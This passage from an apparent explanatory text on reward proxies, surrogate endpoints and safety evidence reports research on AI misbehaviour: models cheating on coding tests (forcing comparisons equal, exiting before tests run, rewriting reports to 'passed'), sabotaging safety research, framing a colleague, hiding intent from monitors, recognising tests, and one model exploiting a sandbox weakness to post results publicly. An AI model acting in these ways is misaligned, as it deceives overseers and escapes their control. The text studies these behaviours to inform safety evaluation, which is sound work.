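All these bounds allow for the worst error consistent with their assumptions. Real training follows a particular path, and some errors on that path do no harm. Shang and colleagues, whose work on improbable outputs came up earlier, explain this through the way policy gradient updates a model. In their simplest setting, training pushes an output up or down at a rate of

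(its current probability) × (its score − the model's average score).

An output that scores below average generally loses probability. An error in the proxy's score for a poor output therefore usually makes no difference if that score is still below average.

The formula also accounts for the helpful errors mentioned earlier, which steer a model away from mediocre outputs. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1 percent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10 percent, and every other output has a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82. Training on the true reward pushes the mediocre output up about 89 times as fast as the best one. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, only the best output scores above average, so training moves directly towards it.

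Shang and colleagues tested a practical version of this with a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. Each prompt contained two instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction the model followed, while the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other, the model could learn only the easier one with partial credit, but both with the stricter reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where only partial credit worked.

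For the same reason, a reward model's accuracy poorly predicts the results of training with it. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and used a separate reward model to stand in for the true reward. The correlation between accuracy and the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4, even with their adjusted measures, and was negative in some settings. A reward model that works well for one language model can work badly for another.

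## Whether a result transfers to other conditions

The transfer premise is that the conditions of use match the conditions of scoring. It covers three steps, and a result can hold across one but not another. The first is from observing to intervening, as when people use a pattern in past records to predict what will happen when someone acts on it. The second is from one environment to another, as when a hospital uses a robot that learned its routes in a different hospital. The third is from a test to an ability, as when people treat a model's score on coding problems as a measure of how well it can program.

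### From observing to intervening

Suppose hospital records show that the courier robot makes the most deliveries on days when it finishes with an almost empty battery. A long day's driving causes both. If the engineers start to reward an empty battery, the robot can earn the reward by driving in circles without delivering anything.

Medicine has well-documented cases of this problem because doctors often judge a treatment by a surrogate endpoint, a measurement or physical sign used in place of an outcome such as death. A trial that measures deaths needs many patients and many years, while a change in blood pressure shows up quickly.

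People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, a 1996 review by Fleming and DeMets, reports that such irregular rhythms are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from heart complications. Three new drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppressed these rhythms effectively. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drugs for patients with life-threatening or severe symptoms, and eventually more than 200,000 Americans a year took them, although no trial had yet shown whether they reduced deaths.

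The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to answer that question. According to a trial record published by Veeva, it ran at 27 centres and was double-blind, so neither patients nor doctors knew who was receiving a drug. The researchers first gave the drugs openly to find patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned only those patients to a drug or a placebo, so the main comparison tested the drugs only in people whose proxy had improved.

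In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients on them were dying. After an average of ten months, the final counts were:

| Cause of death | On a drug (755 patients) | On placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The overall death rates were 8.3 percent with the drugs and 3.5 percent without them, a difference that NEJM Journal Watch (1991) called highly significant. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) says that the drugs made death from an irregular heartbeat 3.6 times as likely. That figure fits the preliminary count of 33 sudden deaths against 9, but the final count gives a ratio of about 2.6. Moricizine stayed in the trial longer but did no better. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on it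 died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it.

The original correlation could not show whether stopping the extra beats would save lives, because records of untreated patients can look the same whether a drug that stops them would help, do nothing or do harm. Suppose 8 percent of patients with frequent extra beats die within a year, but only 2 percent of those without. If the beats cause the whole difference, the drug will cut the death rate from 8 percent to 2. If scarring of the heart causes both the beats and the deaths, the rate will stay at 8 percent. If, in that case, the drug also kills another 3 patients in 100, the rate will rise to 11 percent.

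The trial did not establish how the drugs caused the extra deaths. More patients also died from shock after a new heart attack on the drugs (11) than on placebo (3), so the drugs may have done harm in ways other than by affecting the heart's rhythm.

A surrogate such as cholesterol can fail for one treatment and work for another. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials of diets, hormones and drugs that lower cholesterol. On average, cholesterol fell by 10 percent and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9 percent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent, and total deaths rose by 1 percent. In a later trial, simvastatin, a newer drug, cut cholesterol by 25 percent and total deaths by 30 percent.

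### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, built this dependence on treatment into his definition. For him, a measurement is a surrogate for comparing certain treatments if a test of whether they affect the measurement is also a valid test of whether they affect the true outcome. Let λ be the death rate at time t among patients still alive, S the history of the surrogate up to then, and x the treatment. His main condition is

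λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S).

In the arrhythmia trial, this would mean that patients with the same record of extra beats die at the same rate whether they take the drug or the placebo. The surrogate must also predict death, and the effects of its changes on average risk must not cancel out.

If Prentice's condition holds, researchers can predict deaths from the surrogate. In the invented example, if a drug cut the share of patients with frequent beats from 100 to 20 percent, the predicted death rate would be 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 percent. This calculation applies death rates from untreated patients to treated ones, which is valid only under that condition. The arrhythmia drugs violated it, since they reduced the beats but increased deaths.

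The criterion is hard to use. Checking it requires data on both the surrogate and deaths under the treatment in question, and researchers with enough of those data can measure the effect on deaths directly. A small trial that finds no violation may have missed one. Prentice thought a surrogate established for one treatment might extend to closely related ones, such as variations on a breast-screening programme, but he was "somewhat pessimistic" about the whole idea.

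*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that comparing patients with the same surrogate value is not equivalent to controlling the surrogate in an experiment, because something else may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose half of all patients are frail. Without extra heartbeats, the risk of death is 2 percent for robust patients and 10 percent for frail ones. Extra heartbeats add 2 percentage points to the risk in either group. Without treatment, 20 percent of robust patients and 80 percent of frail patients have extra heartbeats. A drug halves the share of patients with extra heartbeats in each group and does nothing else.

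The drug reduces the overall death rate from 7.0 to 6.5 percent, entirely by reducing extra beats. Among untreated patients without extra beats, a fifth are frail and 3.6 percent die. Among treated patients without extra beats, two fifths are frail, because the drug has stopped the extra beats in many frail patients, and 5.2 percent die. Prentice's condition therefore fails, even though the drug affects deaths only through the surrogate. The same bias can hide a real violation. If a drug also lowered the death rate among patients without extra beats by 1.6 points, it would satisfy the condition, and researchers would wrongly conclude that it worked only by reducing extra beats.

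Assuming that a surrogate meets Prentice's criterion can make a trial look much more informative than it is. Begg and Leung, in *On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials*, discuss Day and Duffy's proposal to compare breast-screening schedules by the state of each tumour at diagnosis instead of by deaths. Relying on the criterion, Day and Duffy calculated that this would shorten the trial and give more information about the effect on deaths. The extra information comes from assuming that the surrogate captures everything that screening changes. If it does, the remaining variation in who dies is noise, and leaving it out makes the estimate more precise. If it doesn't, leaving out the deaths also leaves out part of the effect.

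Statisticians have since proposed other criteria. One, principal stratification, requires that a treatment can change a patient's outcome only if it also changes that patient's surrogate. This is closer to the causal claim that doctors need, but it can't be checked directly because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Fleming and DeMets make a more practical proposal, which is to use surrogates in early trials to decide which drugs to test in a large study, and to require the real outcome in the final trial unless the surrogate has already been rigorously validated.

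A finding of harm may also fail to transfer. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors were wrong to extend the trial's result, without direct evidence, from patients who had recently had a heart attack to people with quite different heart conditions. But that lack of evidence doesn't show that the drug is safe for them.

### From one environment to another

A training score depends only on what a policy does in the situations it meets in training. Suppose the courier robot trains in a hospital where the pharmacy has a green door at the end of a corridor. A policy of going to the end of the corridor earns the same score as a policy of going to the green door. In a second hospital the green door is halfway along the corridor, so only the second policy still works. The score will not distinguish the two policies however long the robot trains in the first hospital. If the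 robot meets ten new situations in the second hospital, with two possible actions in each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to behave there that are all consistent with the same training score.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained the same kinds of model repeatedly, changing little more than the random numbers that started each run. The resulting models did about equally well on ordinary test data but differed when conditions changed, a problem machine-learning researchers call underspecification. For example, models that detected eye disease from photographs varied much more in accuracy when the photographs came from a type of camera absent from the training data. A hospital that had checked only the ordinary test score could not have told which models would work well with that camera.

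*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes measuring underspecification by how many distinct models fit the same data well. It concludes that designers have to add information about the task. In the example, someone has to tell the robot that the door matters, not its position, or train it in buildings where the door is in different positions.

When the surviving policy is competent, its failure can look purposeful. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes an agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, jumping over obstacles as skilfully as before. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent remains capable but behaves as if it had a different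 goal from the one its designers intended.

The game rewarded the agent for getting coins, which was what the designers wanted, so the ranking premise held and only transfer failed. The reward for OpenAI's boat, by contrast, favoured circling from the start. This difference affects the remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that giving an agent like the one in the coin game a better model of the world could make matters worse, because it would then pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

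Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training levels reduced the problem. But variety may not be enough if the unusual levels are rare. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one of every 1,000 levels, and reaching it is worth 1. A policy that always runs to the end averages 0.999. A policy that goes for the coin might be slightly slower and earn 0.99 in every level, so training on the average reward would favour running to the end.

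Training can instead minimise the worst regret over all levels. Running to the end has a regret of 1 in the rare levels, while going for the coin never has a regret above 0.01, so minimising the worst regret favours going for the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training comes close to the highest expected value but not when it comes close to the smallest worst-case expected regret. In the paper's grid worlds, existing methods that look for high-regret levels were more robust than ordinary training, although they did not always find the ideal policy. The protection covers only levels that the training software can generate, so the two policies still tie if the software always puts the coin at the end.

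### Language models

Goal misgeneralisation is harder to show in language models because we seldom know exactly what their training rewarded. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, competently answered questions about how to commit crimes, which its developers had not intended. The paper reports a conjecture that training had rewarded helpfulness on acceptable questions and the model extended this helpfulness to unacceptable ones. But a flaw in the reward could have produced the same behaviour.

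Experiments from 2025 have better controls. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time to a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. Training on the same kind of code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class. Two models can therefore learn to produce nearly identical code but behave very differently in conversation.

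MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also attempted to sabotage a safety-research project in 12 percent of trials. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as much, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The researchers had taught the model about the cheats beforehand and picked tasks that allowed them, so the 12 percent does not estimate how often ordinary training would lead to such sabotage. But the comparison shows that a score counting only passed tests cannot distinguish a model whose cheating leads to wider misbehaviour from one whose cheating mostly does not.

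### Treating the declared reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward with one environment in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, therefore proposes that a robot should treat the declared reward as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than maximise it in every environment.

The paper's example is a robot that has to reach a target and should prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer writes a reward that works well on a map of dirt and grass. The robot then has to cross a map that also contains lava. The designer never considered lava, so the reward includes no penalty for it. A robot that maximises the reward as written will drive through the lava if that is the shortest route.

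Inverse reward design avoids this by reasoning backwards from the reward to the designer's intentions. The robot considers many candidate true rewards, each a list of weights on features such as dirt, grass and lava. For each candidate, it asks how likely a designer with those values would have been to write the reward that it received. The method assumes that

P(declared reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × R),

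where R is the true return, in the training environment, of the behaviour that the declared reward produces there. The number β represents how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The robot then multiplies this probability by its prior for each candidate and rescales the results to add up to 1.

No path on the training map touches lava, so R is the same whatever value lava has. The designer is therefore equally likely to declare this reward whether they hate lava or love it. Although the declared reward gives lava a value of exactly zero, the robot's beliefs about lava do not change from its prior.

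Uncertainty about the value of lava is not enough to keep the robot out of it. Suppose the target is worth 10 and each step costs 1. The short route takes 4 steps and crosses one square of lava, while the long route takes 8 steps and avoids it. If the robot thinks the lava square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, the short route is worth −4, 6 or 16, or 6 on average. The long route is worth 2, so a robot that maximises expected value still drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot cautious by adding a rule that it choose the route with the best worst case. The worst case is −4 for the short route and 2 for the long one, so the robot goes round.

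The reward's other numbers are also only evidence of the true values. Suppose the training map offers a choice between 6 squares of dirt, at a cost of 1 each, and 4 squares of grass. The robot takes the dirt whenever grass costs more than 1.5 per square. A designer who sees the robot behave well with a grass cost of 2 has no reason to change it, even if the true figure is 10. On a new map with 14 squares of dirt and 4 of grass, the robot would cross the grass at a cost of 2 but take the dirt at a cost of 10.

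*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the method reduced reward hacking in experiments by its developers. However, its assumptions about designers are strong. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that designers are assumed to tend to choose rewards that, in the training environment, produce good behaviour by their true values. If there had been lava on the training map and the designer had failed to notice the robot crossing it, the robot would have treated the reward as evidence that lava is harmless. The method also requires information about which environment the designer had in mind and which other rewards the designer could have written.

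The robot must also be able to recognise lava as something new. If its camera records lava as brown ground, the robot will treat it as dirt, without any uncertainty. But a robot that can tell everything apart may be too cautious to do its job. It would avoid a harmless bed of flowers for the same reason that it avoids lava, even if the designer had considered flowers and deliberately set their penalty to zero. Later versions of the method reduce this problem by letting the robot ask the designer questions, which works only if someone can answer before the robot has to act.

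### From a test to an ability

People give a model a coding test to learn how well it codes in general. The test is useful if it has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is meant to measure. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Many of the benchmarks lacked a clear definition of the ability being tested, or mixed it with others. For instance, a logic puzzle that demands a complicated answer format also tests whether a model can follow formatting rules. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. The review examined how benchmarks were designed, so it can't show how far any particular score is wrong, but three cases from 2026 give an idea of the size of the problem.

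ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent for the same model on the same hidden games, using two harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test). The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The other uses features OpenAI designed for its models to preserve their hidden reasoning between moves and summarise long histories.

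These are the best scores on each harness, and they come from different reasoning-time settings. At the highest setting on both, the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 percent. With extra reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7 percent on OpenAI's harness, so memory mattered far more than reasoning time.

OpenAI had already argued for such features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games when OpenAI turned on both features. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own measurements of Astra support its argument.

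The two scores are useful for different purposes. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under identical conditions. Someone who plans to use Astra in a product with the memory features will learn more from the other score. It is a mistake to compare a score from one harness with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9 percent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. Astra's score on that harness was 62.7 percent. Even a perfect score would be far from showing that a model can do everyday work, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says that they do not represent the complexity of the real world.

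In the second case, the disagreement is about what counts as a pass. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

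| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Its standard practice is to count every cheat as a failure, which makes sense for measuring how often the model does the work as instructed. But this can understate ability, since a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it never did. Leaving them out means the remaining attempts are not a random sample, and it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

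METR relied instead on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend, to judge whether the model was dangerously capable. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That conclusion is plausible, but those benchmarks have validity problems of their own. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so even the rate of cheating may not transfer to other settings.

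The third case is a pair of audits of popular coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects, and a model solves a problem if its code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. Of these, at least 59.4 percent had serious faults. Some tests lowered scores by requiring a function name that the problem never mentioned, and others by checking for features that nobody had requested.

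Other faults raise scores, such as when a model has already seen the test problems. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem descriptions, presumably from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, the model's reasoning included details from the software's later release notes.

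The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that a model had found hard, so it overstates the fault rate for the whole benchmark. The faulty problems number about 82, or 16 percent of the 500. A programmer who could solve every sound problem but had no inside knowledge of the faulty ones might score only about 84 percent. The best published score was 80.9 percent, so most of the remaining room for improvement was in faulty problems, where having seen the answer helps more than skill.

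OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An automated review found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. Many tests were again too strict, but some were too lax and accepted incomplete solutions. The engineers identified lax tests as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the automated review.

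The best models had reached 80.3 percent on this benchmark. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks equal to at least about a tenth of the whole set. Two equally skilled models could still get quite different scores if only one had seen the solutions, because it would gain from memory while the other lost marks to the strict tests. It therefore isn't safe to assume that these opposite errors cancel out.

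### When transfer is justified

A result is most likely to transfer when the same mechanism produces the score and the outcome in both settings. Simvastatin's effect on deaths gives doctors some reason to trust cholesterol as a surrogate for another drug that works in the same way, but much less reason to trust it for a hormone that lowers cholesterol. An account of the mechanism has to cover everything the action changes, and experiments usually reveal this better than theory. Doctors had a convincing account of how the arrhythmia drugs would save lives, but a trial found that the drugs increased deaths.

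The new conditions must also lie within those that the test covered. Testing each condition separately may not be enough. If ten conditions can each be present or absent, eleven tests will cover the normal case and each change on its own, but there are 1,024 combinations. A courier robot that copes with crowds and with darkness separately may still fail in a dark, crowded corridor. Designers can test fewer combinations if they have reason to think that the conditions act independently. They should always include tests that separate features that went together in training, such as the green door and the end of the corridor.

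Finally, the score should not have been the target of selection. Choosing the best of many candidates inflates the winner's score, and training on a test can raise the score without raising the ability. The arrhythmia trial selected on its proxy twice, since the researchers chose drugs that suppressed extra beats and then chose patients in whom the drugs did so. The trial was still a fair test, but only because the researchers then counted deaths, which nobody had selected for. Developers can similarly keep a set of equally difficult problems private and use them once, after all training and selection are over. If a model scores 80 percent on the published problems and 60 percent on the private ones, 60 percent is the better guide to how it will do on the next set.

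## What evidence can support a claim of safety

A safety test, like a test of ability, is good evidence only while nobody uses it to train or choose systems.

### Testing the winner again

Suppose a company has built 100 versions of the courier robot, and every version breaks a rule on 5 percent of its trips. The company tests each version on 100 trips and sells the one with the fewest breaches. On average, that version breaks a rule 0.6 times in its test, so the optimizer's curse makes it look more than eight times as safe as it is. If the company tests it on another 100 trips, it will break a rule about five times.

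Choosing by the test can still be sensible. Suppose half the versions break a rule on 2 percent of trips and the other half on 8 percent. The winner will almost always have a clean record over its 100 trips and come from the safer half. The company has picked a good version, but the clean record makes it look better than it is, since a second test of the same length will find about two breaches on average.

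The second test loses its value if the company repeats it until the robot passes. A version that breaks a rule on 2 percent of trips has a 13 percent chance of completing 100 trips without breaking one. In ten attempts, it has a 76 percent chance of passing at least once. Anyone judging the result therefore needs to know how many tests the company ran, including those it did not report.

A second test corrects for luck but not for a fault in the test itself. If the sensor that records breaches doesn't work in the sterile corridor, it will miss breaches there on a thousand more trips too. The company needs a different instrument, or a person standing in the corridor.

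Training a system on a measure usually weakens the measure as evidence more than using it to choose between finished systems does. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising models for bad intentions in their written reasoning did not stop most of the misbehaviour and made the models hide their intent. Training against a monitor can therefore teach a model to satisfy the monitor while still misbehaving. In September 2026 OpenAI released *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its guidelines for training its most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that the automated graders that score a model's work during training should not see its step-by-step reasoning.

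Developers can break this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines a case in which OpenAI's graders had seen the reasoning. OpenAI argued that this had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour. Both arguments suggest that any damage was small, and the second is more direct because it concerns the property that the accident might have harmed. However, the measure could miss a small change.

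### Tests without a failure

Many safety claims rest on a long series of tests in which nothing went wrong. Let p be the chance of failure on each trial and n the number of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, we set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

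p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It puts an upper limit on the failure rate with 95 percent confidence:

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Expected failures in a million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Three thousand trials without a failure are compatible with about 1,000 failures in a million uses. That rate may be acceptable if a failure delays a parcel, but not if it kills a patient. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1 in 630.

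The 95 percent describes how reliable the method is. If the true failure rate were above 1 in 1,000, fewer than 5 percent of such test series would be clean. The chance that a particular system is faulty also depends on how common faulty systems are. Suppose nine in ten systems of this kind fail once in 1,000 uses, and the rest never fail. After 3,000 clean trials, a system still has a 31 percent chance of being faulty.

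Selection can also undermine the rule. If a company has 100 systems that each fail on average once in 1,000 uses, about five of them will complete 3,000 trials without a failure. The company could truthfully report the clean record of any of those five.

The derivation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 100 scenarios with 30 small variations each. If a system that handles one variation always handles the other 29, the company has in effect run only 100 trials, and the upper limit is 3 percent.

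The rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use. If the company tests its robot only by day, but 5 percent of real trips are at night, the tests provide no information about those trips. A robot that fails on every night trip would have a failure rate of 5 percent, fifty times the calculated limit.

A safety test can miss a failure if it ends too soon. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work unsupervised for very long periods. In one internal test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them to a public GitHub page. Earlier models had given up, but this one found a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and posted the results publicly. Finding the weakness took an hour,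 so a test that stopped after half an hour would have recorded no failure.

OpenAI paused access to the model, built tests from the incidents it had seen, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. But it had designed the safeguards in response to failures like these, so the replay is better evidence about known problems than about new ones. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. This is closer to an independent test, but OpenAI does not give the number of sessions, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate.

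### Systems that recognise a test

A system that can tell when someone is testing it may behave well only then. Suppose it recognises 99 percent of tests and never fails in those. Then only about 30 of 3,000 trials show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. If it doesn't fail in those 30 either, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate in real use at about 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent. If it recognises every test, the trials put no limit on that rate.

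A system may also tamper with what its examiners see, as some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's new guidelines tell developers to track how often models detect that they are being tested and to set thresholds that block further progress.

Such a threshold is useful only if developers can measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested. They can count the remarks about being tested in the model's reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the count is only a lower limit. Developers can also make tests more like real use, or look at a sample of real uses that the model has no reason to think are tests.

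### Proofs relative to a model

No practical amount of testing can show that a failure happens less than once in a billion uses. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes using mathematical proof. The approach has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. Where certainty is impossible, the proof may instead establish an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

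For the courier robot, the world model might be a floor plan with 10,000 positions and ten doors that can each be open or closed, which makes about 10 million situations. The specification is that the robot never enters the sterile corridor. In each situation, the verifier checks every move the robot's program could make and confirms that no sequence of moves leads into the corridor. This covers situations so rare that testing would almost certainly miss them.

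The result applies to the floor plan, and to the real hospital only if the plan is accurate. If builders have moved the sterile corridor since someone drew the plan, the robot may drive through it even though the proof is correct. The safety claim therefore still depends on the prediction premise. It also depends on the constraint premise, because a proof about the sterile corridor does not cover the emergency door.

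The chance that the world model is wrong can be much larger than the chance of harm that the proof allows. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if the model is right, and the engineers are 99 percent sure that it is. If they know nothing about what happens when the model is wrong, they can only say that the chance of harm is at most about 1 percent. Lowering the proven bound to one in a billion would barely change that figure.

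Critics of the proposal doubt that anyone can build an accurate enough world model for the tasks people most want AI to do. A floor plan is easy to model, but nobody can precisely describe the bodies and minds that medical advice affects. The specification may be just as hard to write, since a complete list of unacceptable effects would have to include some that people have never stated. Verifying a large neural network is also much harder than verifying a route planner.

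Supporters can reply that the world model need not be exact. It can include many possibilities, and the proof is valid if the truth is among them. For example, if the engineers don't know which of two corridors is sterile, the verifier can require the robot to avoid both. But a model that includes too many possibilities may rule out every useful action. If any corridor might be sterile, the robot can provably meet the specification only by never leaving the pharmacy.

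Engineers can also let the neural network suggest moves and verify only a small program that blocks forbidden ones. If the sensors detect something that contradicts the floor plan, the program can stop the robot. This approach answers much of the objection about large networks, and it is practical wherever stopping is safe. It works less well for an aircraft in flight, or for harm that happens before the sensors detect the mismatch.

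The proposal is therefore most convincing for narrow tasks with explicit rules and a safe way to stop. Nobody has yet written a specification for a general assistant that would let a proof support the broad claim that the system is safe.

### When a high score is a warning

A high score can also be evidence against safety. Suppose one training run in ten produces a model that cheats on its coding tests. Models that cheat always score above 90 percent, while honest ones do so 5 percent of the time. A score above 90 percent then raises the chance that a model cheats from 10 to about 69 percent.

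This is more worrying if the cheating extends beyond coding tests. The main evidence that it may is MacDiarmid and colleagues' *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), the Anthropic study mentioned earlier, in which a model that had learned to cheat also tried to sabotage safety research. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when misbehaviour learned in narrow training spreads to unrelated situations.

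In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the design of the Anthropic study and repeat it with openly available models. The Anthropic researchers used coding tasks from the company's own training and taught their model ways to cheat on them, either by describing the cheats in its instructions or by training it on synthetic documents that discussed them. One cheat made every comparison in the tests come out equal, another ended the program before the tests ran, and a third changed the test report to "passed".

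Ordinary safety training on conversations made the cheating model behave well in similar conversations, but the wider misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. Tests that used only conversations would have missed this misbehaviour.

In inoculation prompting, the remedy described earlier, researchers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. This leaves the coding score just as misleading. MacDiarmid and colleagues found two other remedies that worked: preventing the cheating and using more varied safety training.

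Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat in most settings, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the four runs where models learned to cheat from synthetic documents alone, the average misbehaviour rate across six tests ranged from 5.7 to 12.8 percent.

A single test accounted for most of this. In it, the model acts as a trading assistant and can gain influence by fabricating a legal violation to frame a human colleague. The model with the highest average did this in 65 percent of trials, but averaged only 2.4 percent over the other five tests. A second run of the same model, with different random numbers, framed the colleague in 39 percent of trials.

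Some of the misbehaviour may not come from cheating. In two of the four models, training on the synthetic documents increased misbehaviour before any training on coding tasks. One comparison model, trained on tasks where the cheats did not work, also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour.

Golechha and colleagues also found that a penalty on KL divergence, which keeps a model close to its baseline, could make cheating harder to detect. Models trained with the penalty misbehaved less in other ways but still learned to cheat. Their written reasoning, however, was about solving the problem properly. Someone reading it would have been misled, even though nobody had trained the models to fool a monitor.

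Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests that a model could pass only by cheating, so a high score is direct evidence of misconduct. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time, and they scored worse on a combined measure of misbehaviour than models that had not learned to cheat.

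Inoculation prompting worked in this experiment. With it, models that cheated scored about the same on the misbehaviour measure as those that didn't. Golechha and colleagues had found no such benefit, but in comments on the same study they agreed that low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much from their result.

Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate a model before its training on coding tasks. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking (earning a high reward in ways the designers did not intend) as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model seemed to accept this view. It described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged, and approved of its own cheating more than the original model did.

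After learning to cheat, however, these models behaved worse than the ones without such documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, their misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. Part of the gap existed before training on coding tasks, but a difference remained when the researchers left out the test that accounted for most of that early gap. A model's stated attitudes were therefore poor evidence of how it would behave after further training.

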